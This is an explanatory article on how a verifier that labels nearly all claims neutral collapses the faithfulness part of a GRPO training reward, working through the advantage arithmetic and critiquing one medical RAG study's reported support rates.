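# Reward collapse when a verifier labels nearly all claims neutral

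## How a verifier's verdicts on claims become a training reward

Developers can train a language model to keep its answers faithful to evidence by adding a verifier, which compares each claim in an answer with the evidence and labels it entailed, contradicted or neutral. The training program converts these verdicts into a reward, and the model learns to write answers that earn more of it. If neutral claims earn zero and the verifier labels nearly every claim neutral, the reward collapses, meaning that the verifier's part of it is nearly the same for every answer.

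Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, measured this failure in a system that answers medical questions. Asked "Could eating psoriasis flakes cause prion disease?", their model replied that prion disease, a rare and fatal brain disorder, was highly unlikely. The reply was reasonable, but the verifier labeled more than 97% of claims neutral regardless of the evidence, so rewards based on its verdicts did not favor well-supported answers over unsupported ones.

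### From an answer to a list of verdicts

The evidence comes from a search. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever looks up passages related to the question, and the language model writes its answer with those passages in its input. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) describes the method as combining two memories, the knowledge stored in the model's parameters during training and an external collection of text. People can inspect the external collection and replace it when the world changes. In the medical system, the collection includes research abstracts, clinical reference articles and textbooks, and the model decides when to search.

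A model that has the passages may still not keep to them. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) tested PerplexityAI, a commercial system with its own search engine, on writing biographies of people who have Wikipedia pages. Copying the right page would have earned a perfect score, but human annotators found that Wikipedia supported only 71.5% of the facts in its answers.

That percentage counts facts because sentences are too coarse a unit. The average ChatGPT sentence in the same study held 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. A single verdict on such a sentence either accepts the unsupported pieces or rejects the supported ones. Min and colleagues therefore split each answer into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and computed the share that the source supports.

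*It's All Training* (2026) uses one language model, DeepSeek-V3, to split an answer into claims and label each one Supported, Contradicted or Inconclusive against the subject's Wikipedia article. An answer about Scipio Africanus, for example, yields claims such as "Scipio Africanus was a Roman general". Answers typically yield between 5 and 25 claims. A training system can do the same with every answer its model writes during training. The support rate is the share of an answer's claims that the verifier labels entailed.

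Labelling a claim is a case of natural language inference (NLI), which *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (Romanov and Shivade, 2018) defines as determining whether one can infer a hypothesis from a premise. In a RAG system, the claim is the hypothesis and the retrieved evidence is the premise. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) gives strict definitions of the labels for clinical text. Evidence entails a claim if the claim is true in every possible situation where the evidence is true. Evidence contradicts a claim if no possible situation makes both true. Evidence is neutral toward a claim if the claim could be either true or false when the evidence is true.

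Take an invented claim about a patient, "She takes insulin every day", and three possible passages from her record.

| Evidence passage | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "She has type 1 diabetes and injects insulin before each meal." | Entailed | Insulin before each meal means insulin every day. |
| "Her doctor diagnosed type 2 diabetes in 2019." | Neutral | Some people with type 2 diabetes take insulin and others do not. |
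| "She controls her type 2 diabetes by diet and has never used insulin." | Contradicted | The passage and the claim cannot both be true. |

The three rows have the same claim but different evidence. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) therefore treats "not enough information", the usual name for neutral in fact-checking research, as a property of a claim and its evidence together. The patient may well take insulin every day, but the diagnosis alone does not show whether they do.

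Human judges find it hardest to separate entailed claims from neutral ones. Even in the first row, a strict reader could object that the patient might fast on some days. Romanov and Shivade found this problem when they had one clinician write statements about patients and another label them "definitely true", "maybe true" or "definitely false". Agreement was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Most disagreements were between "definitely true" and "maybe true", because one clinician was thinking of what is generally true and the other of an exception, such as a patient who was lying. A cautious verifier will probably also err between these two categories, by labeling entailed claims neutral.

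### What a neutral verdict can mean

A neutral verdict is correct when the evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim, and fact-checking prompts often require it in such cases. *LLMpedia* (2026) requires its judge to return "insufficient" whenever the evidence does not mention the subject of the claim. Without this rule, a naive judge would treat missing evidence as counter-evidence and inflate the count of false claims.

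A verifier can also label a claim neutral when the evidence does settle it. Suppose the patient's record contains the diagnosis and a sentence about injections before each meal. If the system cuts passages to a fixed length and that sentence falls past the cut, the verifier receives only the diagnosis. It returns neutral, which is correct for the text it received but wrong for the full record. The verifier might also receive the whole record and fail to connect "before each meal" with "every day". The label alone does not distinguish either error from a claim that the model made up.

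Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, told the cases apart by tracing each claim's annotated evidence through a fact-checking system, from the store to the verdict. The system wrongly gave "not enough information" for 34 claims that, according to the annotators, the evidence supported or refuted. The judging model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of these and reached a verdict on the other 18. Automatic rules meant to catch poorly supported verdicts then overturned these 18 verdicts.

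One claim in that study said that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country. The model retrieved the right sentence and wrote in its reasoning that the sentence refuted the claim, but entered "supported" in the verdict field. A rule then checked for a supporting passage, found none, and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

Pavlíček and colleagues deliberately made the evidence easy to find by searching small stores that held only annotated passages, and they used a single model with 9 billion parameters. The figure of 33 in 34 therefore describes the errors that remain once retrieval has worked, and doesn't estimate how often verifiers in other settings overlook good evidence. When the same system had to search the full collections, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points.

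How a verifier learned the neutral label also affects what the label means. Qiu and colleagues trained a verifier whose only examples of insufficient evidence were empty placeholders. It recognised placeholders perfectly but failed on all 54 test cases with relevant but incomplete evidence, mostly labelling those claims supported. This error is the reverse of labelling supported claims neutral, and it shows that a verifier that seldom answers neutral is not necessarily a good one.

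In the medical study, a separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, labelled most claims in the trained model's answers as entailed. Ji and colleagues concluded that the answers were grounded in evidence and that their verifier had failed to detect this.

### Faithfulness and correctness

A claim can be entailed by a passage and still be false. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) measures correctness by comparing an answer with a known right answer, and faithfulness by checking whether the answer's claims follow directly from the retrieved passages. If the retrieved passage comes from an old textbook and gives an outdated dosage, a model that repeats the dosage is faithful but wrong. A model that instead recalls the current dosage from its training is correct but unfaithful.

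Designers who want answers to be both correct and faithful put both qualities into the reward. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) trains a search agent on a reward that combines the accuracy of its final answer with separate rewards for faithful reasoning. Ji and colleagues start with a score that depends mainly on agreement with a reference answer, then scale it up or down according to the verifier's verdicts. A wrong answer therefore scores low, however faithful it is.

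Researchers also disagree about how neutral claims should affect faithfulness. Some measures count an answer as faithful if the evidence contradicts nothing in it. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used one such tool, DeepEval, and reported scores between 0.893 and 0.902 for systems that retrieved passages. A system that retrieved nothing scored 0.978, since there was no evidence for it to contradict. The medical study's "faithfulness" figure is similar, as it measures the share of answers without a contradicted claim. If a verifier called every claim neutral, every answer would get a perfect score on that measure, but the support rate would be zero.

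### From verdicts to reward

In reinforcement learning, the type of training that uses such rewards, the language model being trained is called the policy. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) explain in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* that the term fits because a language model, like a policy, assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. They used reinforcement learning to train summarisation models, with an NLI model's judgement of the summary against the source article as the reward.

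A rollout is one answer sampled from the policy, the model being trained, along with any searches the model made while producing it. Sampling is random, so the same question can produce different rollouts. The training program assigns each rollout a number, called the reward, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the token choices in higher-reward rollouts more probable.

The designer gives each verdict a score and averages the scores over the claims in the answer. This average is the verifier term, φ. In the medical study, a contradicted claim lowers φ by more than an entailed claim raises it, on the grounds that in medicine a claim the evidence contradicts is worse than one nobody has verified.

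Designers give a neutral claim a score of zero because an unverified claim seems neither good nor bad. A positive score would reward the model for unsupported claims, and a negative score would penalize it for true claims whenever the retriever missed the right passage or the verifier misread it. Zero is a sensible score for an occasional neutral verdict and becomes a problem only when almost every verdict is neutral.

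Whether a reward has any effect depends on how the training method uses it. The medical system uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that needs fewer computing resources. PPO usually trains a second model, about as large as the policy, to predict the reward, and compares each result with that prediction. GRPO replaces the second model's prediction with the average reward of a group of rollouts sampled for the same question (64 of them in *DeepSeekMath*). A rollout's advantage is its reward minus that average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes a rollout's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

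A reward therefore affects what the policy learns only when it differs between rollouts for the same question. If eight answers to the psoriasis question all receive a reward of 0.6, each reward equals the average, so the update favours none of them. The same happens if the rewards are all 0 or all 1. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains models on mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong reward, accordingly keeps only groups that contain at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

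The problem is harder to notice when the reward has several parts. If the eight answers differ in correctness, their total rewards differ, so the advantages are not zero and the policy keeps changing and may improve. This can happen even when the verifier labels every claim in all eight answers neutral, but then none of the improvement comes from the verifier's judgement of the evidence.

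## Why a constant verdict drops out of the gradient

Ji and colleagues compute the reward for each answer as

R = r_base × (1 + αφ) + P_fmt

The base reward, r_base, measures agreement with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The factor α, which is 1 in the main runs, sets how strongly the verifier term φ scales r_base. P_fmt is a format penalty of −0.5 for an answer without the required tags, −0.3 for one shorter than 50 characters, and 0 otherwise.

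For an answer with K claims, the verifier term also takes the verifier's confidence into account:

φ = (s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + s_K p_K) / K

A claim's score s is +1 if the verifier labels it entailed, 0 if neutral and −1.5 if contradicted. The confidence in that label is p, between 0 and 1. At full confidence (p = 1), an answer with one entailed and one neutral claim has φ = (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. An answer with one contradicted and two neutral claims has φ = (−1.5 + 0 + 0)/3 = −0.5. With α = 1, the first answer receives 1.5 times its base reward and the second receives half of its base reward.

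With μ for the group's mean reward and σ for its standard deviation, the GRPO advantage of answer i is

A_i = (R_i − μ) / (σ + ε)

where ε is one millionth and prevents division by zero. Every token in the answer gets the same advantage.

### A group of four answers

Suppose the policy samples four answers to one question, none of which gets a format penalty. Answers A and B match the reference better than C and D do. The evidence supports A and C but contradicts a claim in each of B and D.

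| Answer | Base reward | φ | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if φ = 0 for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | +0.5 | 0.9 | +1.46 | +1 |
| B | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.73 | +1 |
| C | 0.4 | +0.5 | 0.6 | +0.37 | −1 |
| D | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −1.10 | −1 |

With a working verifier, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.274. Training makes A more probable and B less probable, although both match the reference equally well. C gets a small positive advantage because the evidence supports it.

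If the verifier labels every claim neutral, each reward equals the base reward, the mean is still 0.5, and the standard deviation falls to 0.1. B now has an advantage of +1, so training reinforces an answer that the evidence contradicts. It also makes C less probable, although the evidence supports C. The advantages are about as large as before because dividing by the standard deviation rescales the remaining differences to the same spread.

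If all four base rewards are instead 0.6, a working verifier would produce rewards of 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3 and advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1, so the update would depend only on the evidence. If the verifier labels everything neutral, all four rewards stay at 0.6 and every advantage is zero.

A collapsed verifier removes the faithfulness signal from every group, but it removes the whole reward-driven gradient only from groups whose answers also score the same on the rest of the reward. Ji and colleagues conflate these outcomes in their abstract, where they write that log-probability scoring, which chooses a verdict by the probability a language model assigns to each label, ends up "collapsing the RL gradient to zero". Their description of the reward is more precise. They explain that if nearly all verdicts are neutral, the multiplier becomes 1, which "removes its gradient contribution".

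Complete ties are probably uncommon in their system. The base reward weights an exact match with the reference at 0.58, word overlap (F1) at 0.25 and length at 0.17. The model's answers typically run to 200–400 characters and the references to more than 500, so exact matches should be very rare. Every answer of at least 80 characters gets the full length score. The answers therefore differ mainly in word overlap, and two sampled answers rarely have exactly the same F1 score. If their scores are 0.15 and 0.25, their base rewards differ by only 0.025, but GRPO would still give them advantages of −1 and +1 in a group of two. With a collapsed verifier, such groups mostly train the policy to share words with the reference.

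In one control run that fits this account, Ji and colleagues set α to 0, which changes the reward in the same way as setting φ to 0, but still showed the policy the verifier's feedback. The resulting model scored 0.576 on BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to physicians' reference answers, compared with 0.538 for the untrained model. This was a single training run, but the result suggests that the policy kept learning from the rest of the reward.

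Even when all rewards tie, the gradient is not quite zero, because the medical system's training objective also includes a small KL penalty for moving away from the starting model (weight 0.001) and an entropy term that affects how varied the policy's token choices are (weight 0.005). *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) points out that the KL penalty still pulls the policy toward the reference model when all rewards tie. On hard questions, the policy can then drift or even unlearn what it knew.

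### Why any constant has this effect

The faithfulness signal disappears when φ has the same value c for every answer in a group, even if c is not zero. If the reward adds the verifier term to the base reward, every reward and the group mean shift by αc, so the differences from the mean don't change. If the reward multiplies the two, as in the medical system, the factor 1 + αc scales both these differences and σ, so it cancels when the differences are divided by σ.

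In the group above, c = 0.5 gives rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and c = −0.5 gives 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1 in both cases, as with c = 0. A verifier that labelled every claim entailed with the same confidence would contribute as little as one that labelled every claim neutral.

The cancellation requires 1 + αc to be positive. If a verifier labelled every claim contradicted with full confidence, c would be −1.5 and the factor −0.5, so better answers would get lower rewards. Ji and colleagues state that φ lies between −1 and +1, which is compatible with a score of −1.5 only if the program clips the result. At a score of −1, every reward is zero before the format penalty. Because the program adds that penalty after the multiplication, a constant factor changes how much correctness counts relative to format, but it still carries no information about the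 evidence.

Agrawal and colleagues prove the same invariance for their own method, which assigns an advantage to each reasoning step. They regard it as a safeguard because a phrase that raises every score in a group equally leaves the advantages unchanged, so the policy gains nothing by using it. A verifier's constant verdict cancels for the same reason.

The verdict drops out of the gradient whenever it is constant within a group, even if it varies between groups. Suppose a verifier labels every claim in answers about common drugs "entailed" and every claim in answers about rare diseases "neutral". Its labels vary across the training set, but φ is still nearly the same for all answers to any one question, so the policy learns nothing about which of those answers is better supported.

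Scoring neutral as zero also discards the verifier's confidences. If every claim is entailed, φ equals the average confidence, which can differ between answers. Suppose it is 0.9 for A and C and 0.6 for B and D. The advantages are then +1.39, +0.45, −0.60 and −1.23, so A still ranks above B. That helps only if the confidences follow the evidence. If every claim is neutral, each confidence is multiplied by zero, so a claim that the verifier nearly labelled entailed counts the same as a claim on a subject that the passages never mention.

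The verdict still varies when a verifier labels 97% of claims neutral. If a group has four answers with five claims each, and each claim independently has a 97% chance of a neutral label, the chance that all twenty are neutral is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. In the other 46% of groups, at least one claim gets a different label.

A single non-neutral label can have a large effect. If all four base rewards are 0.6 and the verifier labels one claim in A entailed, A's advantage is +1.73 and the other three have advantages of −0.58 each. One verdict out of twenty therefore produces full-sized updates. These updates improve faithfulness only if the rare labels follow the evidence, and there is little reason to expect that from a verifier that labels claims neutral regardless of the evidence.

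### Why small differences in reward slow learning

The problem affects reinforcement learning in general, not only GRPO. Training raises the average reward by shifting probability from some answers to others. The probabilities always sum to one, so if every answer earns the same reward, no shift changes the average, and the gradient is zero.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, extended this result to rewards that are nearly equal. They proved that, for a given input, the size of the expected gradient is at most

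6 × L × γ × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

where L is the length of the output in tokens and γ measures how strongly the model's token scores respond to changes in its parameters. If the standard deviation falls to an eighth, the bound falls to a quarter. The average reward does not appear in the bound, so a policy can get stuck while its answers are still poor. The Adam optimiser, which rescales updates automatically, does not solve this. It rescales the gradient for a whole batch, and inputs with nearly equal rewards still contribute very little to it.

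In the same study, Razin and colleagues trained models on seven text-generation datasets with PPO. In three of these, many inputs had low and almost identical rewards. On one of the three, NarrativeQA, which asks questions about passages of text, training reached an average reward of 0.101. They then tried higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied outputs, but all nine settings did worse. Training the model on example answers before PPO raised the average reward to 0.537.

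The examples helped because the original model often continued the passage instead of answering the question, so nearly all its outputs earned the same low reward. After seeing examples, it produced some better answers, which the reward function scored higher. With a collapsed verifier, the answers already differ in faithfulness, but the labels do not reflect the difference. Teaching the policy to write more varied answers would not help, because the verifier would label their claims neutral too.

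A reward can also rank answers correctly and still train a policy slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on how long the average reward takes to rise by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to variance^(−1/3), so a thousandfold drop in the reward's variance makes it ten times larger.

To test this, they took the true reward, which defined the correct ranking of answers in their experiment, and shrank the gaps between answers' scores without changing their order. The resulting reward ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of 0.111. A learned reward model with a variance of 0.630 ranked 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly, yet policies trained with it improved faster on the true reward. Across the rewards they compared, variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the training reward after one pass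 through the data, and at 0.83 with the rise in the true reward.

However, high variance is not sufficient. In another of their experiments, the publicly available reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match. The variance also depends on the policy, so a developer cannot determine it from the verifier alone. The same reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's typical answers and nearly identical scores to another's.

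These results apply to the medical system with two qualifications. First, the proofs concern the gradient of the average reward, whereas GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges small differences. Razin and colleagues nevertheless found that the implications of their 2025 theory held in experiments with GRPO. Second, the theory concerns the total reward. In the group of four answers, collapse lowers the variance of the reward from 0.075 to 0.01. The remaining variance comes from the base reward, and training on that reward can proceed at a normal pace, so we cannot tell from the total variance whether the verifier still contributes.

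### What changes to the training algorithm can repair

Several training methods deal with tied rewards. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models on mathematics, drops groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong, as *Reasoning Curriculum* does, and samples other questions until the batch is full. When the developers added this step to their other changes, the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 42 to 50.

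This filter would not restore a lost faithfulness signal. In the group of four, the base rewards still differ after the verifier collapses, so the group passes the filter and training reinforces B. The filter would save computation by removing groups whose rewards are all equal, but the policy would learn nothing about evidence from the groups that remain. A developer could instead drop groups in which φ is constant. With the 97% verifier, that would remove over half of the groups in the calculation above and keep those with a stray label.

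*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises DAPO for discarding hard questions, which a model may most need to practise, and samples more answers to them instead. This makes sense in mathematics, where a larger sample may contain a right answer that the checker will mark correct. A larger sample of medical answers may also contain a well-supported one, but a collapsed verifier will label its claims neutral like all the others.

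Another approach keeps the parts of the reward separate. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that GRPO loses information when it adds several rewards before normalising them. With two answers and two rewards, each either 0 or 1, GRPO assigns advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 if the answers total 0 and 1 (Liu and colleagues compute the standard deviation slightly differently from Ji and colleagues). It assigns the same advantages if the totals are 0 and 2, although the second answer satisfies both criteria. GDPO normalises each reward within the group, adds the results, then normalises again over the whole batch. Before that last step, the advantages for totals of 0 and 2 are −1.41 and +1.41.

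GDPO outperformed GRPO in Liu and colleagues' tests on tool use, mathematics and programming, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a search agent. Applying GDPO to the medical system would mean treating φ as a separate reward. Ji and colleagues instead multiply the two parts of the reward so that a faithful but wrong answer cannot score well. Liu and colleagues describe a rule that could give similar protection by counting one reward only if another reaches a set threshold.

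Separate normalisation would help when the verifier's verdicts are right but produce only small differences in φ. Suppose φ is +0.05 for A and C and −0.05 for B and D. If the program adds φ to the base reward and then normalises, B has an advantage of +0.45 and C has −0.45, so correctness has much more effect than faithfulness. If it normalises them separately, B and C both come to zero before the batch step, and faithfulness counts as much as correctness.

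If φ is zero for every answer, its deviation from the mean is also zero, and B is back at +1. A single stray label is worse, because it can move an answer's advantage more than correctness does. If the verifier labels one claim in A entailed and everything else neutral, the normalised verifier term is +1.73 for A and −0.58 for the others, while the normalised base rewards are +1 and −1. GDPO amplifies differences in φ whether or not they reflect the evidence, so it suits a weak verifier better than a collapsed one.

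When every sampled answer to a mathematics problem is wrong, Agrawal and colleagues use a separate model to score each step of the reasoning. Unlike filtering or normalisation, this adds judgements that the original reward did not contain. Problems with no correct samples are common, and before training, a 7-billion-parameter model got no reward on 41.7% of the problems in the MATH dataset. The method improved that model's average accuracy on six benchmarks by about 12%.

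Adding a second score would not be enough if that score ignored the evidence. In *Learning from Own Solutions*, Shan, Guo and colleagues (2026) also fill in the missing signal when all answers fail, but by rewarding diversity. They pick one failed answer at random, show it to the model, and measure how much the model's predictions for the other answers change. Answers with larger changes get higher advantages, which encourages the policy to explore. In a group where the verifier labelled everything neutral, this would favour unusual answers whether or not the evidence supported them.

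A version of Agrawal and colleagues' method for faithfulness would need a second judge that compares claims with the evidence, and a different trigger for using it. Their method calls the second model only when every answer earns zero. In the medical system, the base rewards would usually prevent that even after the verifier had collapsed. The program would have to check φ separately and use the second judge whenever φ was the same for every answer in the group.

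## The medical verifier that called over 97% of claims neutral

In a May 2026 preprint, Ji and colleagues trained the same policy with four verifiers. One verifier collapsed, labeling over 97% of claims neutral, yet the policy trained with it scored about as well on answer quality as the best of the other three policies.

### One agent, four verifiers

The policy started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model with 7 billion parameters. It has two tools. The search tool takes a query and returns the five closest matches from 26 million passages of medical text. The check tool sends a draft answer to the verifier and returns the verdicts. At each turn, the policy either uses a tool or gives its final answer inside answer tags. Early in training, the policy may never use the check tool, so the program also checks final answers automatically until the question reaches its limit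 on checks.

The 1,513 training questions come from three collections. MedRedQA contains questions posted on a Reddit forum and answered by verified clinicians. LiveQA-Med contains questions the public sent to the US National Library of Medicine, and PubMedQA contains questions based on the titles of research articles. The main results use four test sets with 1,479 questions in total.

| Test set | Questions | Content |
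|---|---|---|
| Medical | 87 | Questions held back from the three training collections |
| MedicationQA | 674 | Questions about drug safety |
| BioASQ-Y/N | 618 | Yes/no questions about biomedical research |
| MedQuAD | 100 | Consumer questions from US National Institutes of Health websites |

In their limitations section, Ji and colleagues describe all four sets as out-of-distribution (unlike the training data), but the 87 Medical questions are not. Their averages give each set equal weight, so the 100 MedQuAD questions count as much as the 674 on drug safety. They left a fifth set, MEDIQA, out of the averages because one of the trained policies never searched on it.

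The comparison changed only the verifier and kept the starting model, retriever and reward weights the same. The verifier that collapsed was Meditron-3-8B, a medical language model, with log-probability scoring. The others were a small classifier trained on clinical NLI, the commercial model GPT-4o-mini, and a hybrid in which GPT-4o-mini extracts the claims and Meditron labels them.

The runs also differed in length, from 93 to 377 training steps depending on the configuration. The amount of evidence may have varied too, since Ji and colleagues say that every run cut the retrieved text to 768 tokens but elsewhere give the collapsed baseline a limit of 256.

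### Meditron's verdicts

The Meditron verifier treats each sentence of an answer as a claim and picks a verdict from the probabilities of the three labels. It labelled 97–99% of claims neutral, and the support rate based on its verdicts was 0%.

Ji and colleagues found the same collapse in four checkpoints (saved versions of the policy), trained for 93 or 188 steps under different settings. For all four, Meditron's support rate was 0% and it labelled at least 97% of claims neutral.

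A claim that is neither neutral nor entailed must be contradicted, so the remaining 1–3% of verdicts were all contradictions, unless the 0% entailment figure was rounded. At full confidence, these would give φ an average between −0.015 and −0.045. The verifier term was therefore slightly negative on average, and the few verdicts that affected the reward all lowered it.

Meditron's 81.2% accuracy on NLI does not rule out a weak verifier, although Ji and colleagues argue that it does. The figure comes from an earlier paper by the same team, *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026), in which they fine-tuned Meditron on verdicts from GPT-4.1 and measured how well it reproduced them. The F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the claims with a given label and seldom applies the label wrongly, was 92.9 out of 100 for neutral claims, 46.3 for entailed claims and 23.4 for contradicted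 ones. Even after fine-tuning, Meditron was reliable mainly on neutral claims, and the reward experiment appears to have used it without that fine-tuning.

### What GPT-4o-mini found in the same policy's answers

GPT-4o-mini labelled 80.1% of the claims in answers from the policy trained with Meditron as entailed. The support rate ranged from 72.5% on the Medical set to 85.1% on MedQuAD. Ji and colleagues conclude from this result that Meditron missed well-supported answers.

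The 80.1% figure is probably too high. GPT-4o-mini's prompt penalised neutral verdicts, which would push doubtful claims towards one of the other labels. GPT-4o-mini also extracted its own claims, so the two verifiers did not label the same set of claims.

Support rates also depend heavily on the judge. For *MedRAGChecker*, Ji and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 label the same claims against the same evidence. The two models agreed on 96.2% of labels for PubMedQA, but only 68.9% for LiveQA and 32.1% for MedRedQA. The medical system's training questions came from these three collections. GPT-4o-mini is smaller than both models, and nobody compared its verdicts on the trained policy's answers with those of human experts.

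None of this comes close to explaining the whole gap between 0% and 80.1%. If half of GPT-4o-mini's entailed verdicts were wrong, the evidence would still support 40% of the claims, but Meditron labeled none of them entailed. However, the 80.1% does not show that training made the answers better grounded, because Ji and colleagues report no support rate for the untrained model.

### Why answer quality hid the failure

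The policy trained with Meditron scored 0.599 on BERTScore, almost the same as the policy trained with the classifier (0.600) and higher than the untrained model (0.538). The share of answers without a contradicted claim was also similar, at 0.964 for the Meditron policy and 0.972 for the classifier policy. A developer looking only at these scores would have had no reason to suspect that one of the verifiers had stopped working.

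Ji and colleagues credit the improvement to what they call format regularisation. They say the automatic check forces the policy to write answers that the program can parse, whatever the verdicts are. The collapsed-verifier policies put 98.9% of their answers in valid tags and scored 0.595 on BERTScore, compared with 58.6% and 0.537 for a search-only baseline.

Better formatting could explain why the policy trained with Meditron beat the search-only baseline, but not why it beat the untrained model. The untrained model put 100% of its answers in valid tags and scored 0.538, while the trained policy did so for 95.7% of its answers and scored higher.

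It is also unclear how the automatic check would enforce a format. In Ji and colleagues' pseudocode, the check runs after the policy has given its final answer, and the rollout then ends, so the policy cannot correct anything in response. The format penalty is a more direct influence because it applies whether or not the verifier works.

Word overlap with the reference answers, the part of the base reward most likely to differ between rollouts, also hardly improved. The F1 score for this overlap was 0.191 for the untrained model and 0.197 for the policy trained with Meditron. Training may have made the answers more like the physicians' in content or style without adding much shared wording, which would raise BERTScore but not F1. Ji and colleagues did not test this.

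### The repeats on Llama and Qwen3

To test whether the collapse depended on the policy, Ji and colleagues trained two other models with the same verifiers. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from a different developer, reached a BERTScore of 0.597 with Meditron as its verifier. Meditron again gave the model's answers a support rate of 0%.

This fits the claim that the fault lies in the verifier, but a support rate of 0% can have other causes. When GPT-4o-mini was the verifier for Llama, the support rate by its own verdicts was also 0%, although it labelled most of the other two models' claims entailed. Half of that policy's answers had no valid tags, which may partly explain this. On MEDIQA, the classifier policy got 0% by default because it had retrieved no evidence. For Llama with Meditron, Ji and colleagues don't report the share of neutral verdicts or GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on the answers, the two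 figures that made the original result convincing.

The result for Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from the same family as the main policy, is harder to interpret because it is unclear which model judged the claims. Its support rate was 51.0% with Meditron as the verifier. A note in the main results table attributes this figure to GPT-4o-mini, but two appendix tables list it without the note, and the main text calls it "verifier-recognized grounding". If Meditron produced the verdicts, it did not collapse on this policy. If GPT-4o-mini produced them, Meditron may have collapsed again, but the policy's answers were much less well supported than those of Qwen2.5-7B, which had a support rate of 80.1%.

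Other Qwen3-4B results have problems. The hybrid verifier's support rate is 53.2% in the main table and 93.0% in the appendix, for what should be the same configuration. Ji and colleagues also write that they postponed the hybrid runs on both extra models, but they report scores for those runs.

### Which judge produced which support rate

A support rate is meaningful only if the reader knows who did the labelling. The study gives conflicting information about this.

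| Policy and training verifier | Support rate | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Meditron | 0% | Meditron |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Meditron | 80.1% | GPT-4o-mini |
| Qwen2.5-7B, classifier | 54.0% | Unclear: the classifier or GPT-4o-mini |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini | 86.1% | GPT-4o-mini |
| Qwen2.5-7B, verdicts shown but not rewarded (α = 0) | 34.5% | Not stated |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meditron | 0% | Meditron |
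| Qwen3-4B, Meditron | 51.0% | GPT-4o-mini in one table, not stated in two others |

The classifier's 54.0% matters most because Ji and colleagues use it to show that a different verifier avoids the collapse. They contrast it with Meditron's 0% and present both figures as verdicts on the same claims, which implies that the classifier labelled them. But they write in their limitations section that GPT-4o-mini computed the support rate.

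If GPT-4o-mini judged both policies, the one trained with the collapsed verifier had better-supported answers, at 80.1% compared with 54.0% for the one trained with a working verifier. If the classifier judged the policy trained with it, the two figures come from different judges and cannot be used to rank the policies. Either way, the support rates do not show that a working verifier made the answers more faithful.

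A separate table compares runs with and without a triage controller, which sets each question's budget according to its apparent difficulty. There, the classifier policy without triage has a support rate of 80.1% instead of 54.0%. Its BERTScore and tag rate also exactly match the Meditron policy's main results, so this row is probably a copying error. For the GPT-4o-mini policy with triage and other safeguards, the support rate is 100% in the text but 88.2% in the table.

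It is also unclear how the study counts answers written without any evidence, but its averages seem to leave them out. With triage on, the GPT-4o-mini policy made 0.31 searches per question, so at most 31% of the questions had any retrieved evidence. If answers without evidence counted as unsupported, as on MEDIQA, a support rate of 88.2% would be practically impossible. The Meditron policy made 0.81 searches per question without triage, so it answered at least 19% of questions without searching. Its 80.1% probably describes only the remaining answers.

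The results for Meditron also conflict. In the main text, raising the evidence limit from 256 to 768 tokens increases Meditron's support rate from 0% to 35.7%. But the appendix labels one of its four collapsed checkpoints as having this fix, and that checkpoint's support rate is still 0%.

### Two runs with almost the same reward

Except for the few claims Meditron labels as contradictions, a run with Meditron as the verifier should train the policy on the same reward as the control run with α = 0. With the triage controller on in both runs, Ji and colleagues report a BERTScore of 0.605 for the Meditron run and 0.576 for the α = 0 run.

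The BERTScore difference of 0.029 is nearly half of the best policy's improvement over the untrained model. The support rates seem even further apart, at 34.5% for the α = 0 run and about 80%, by GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, for the Meditron policy without triage. That gap may come from using different judges, since the judge for the α = 0 run is not stated. The BERTScore difference doesn't depend on the judge, because BERTScore uses no verdicts.

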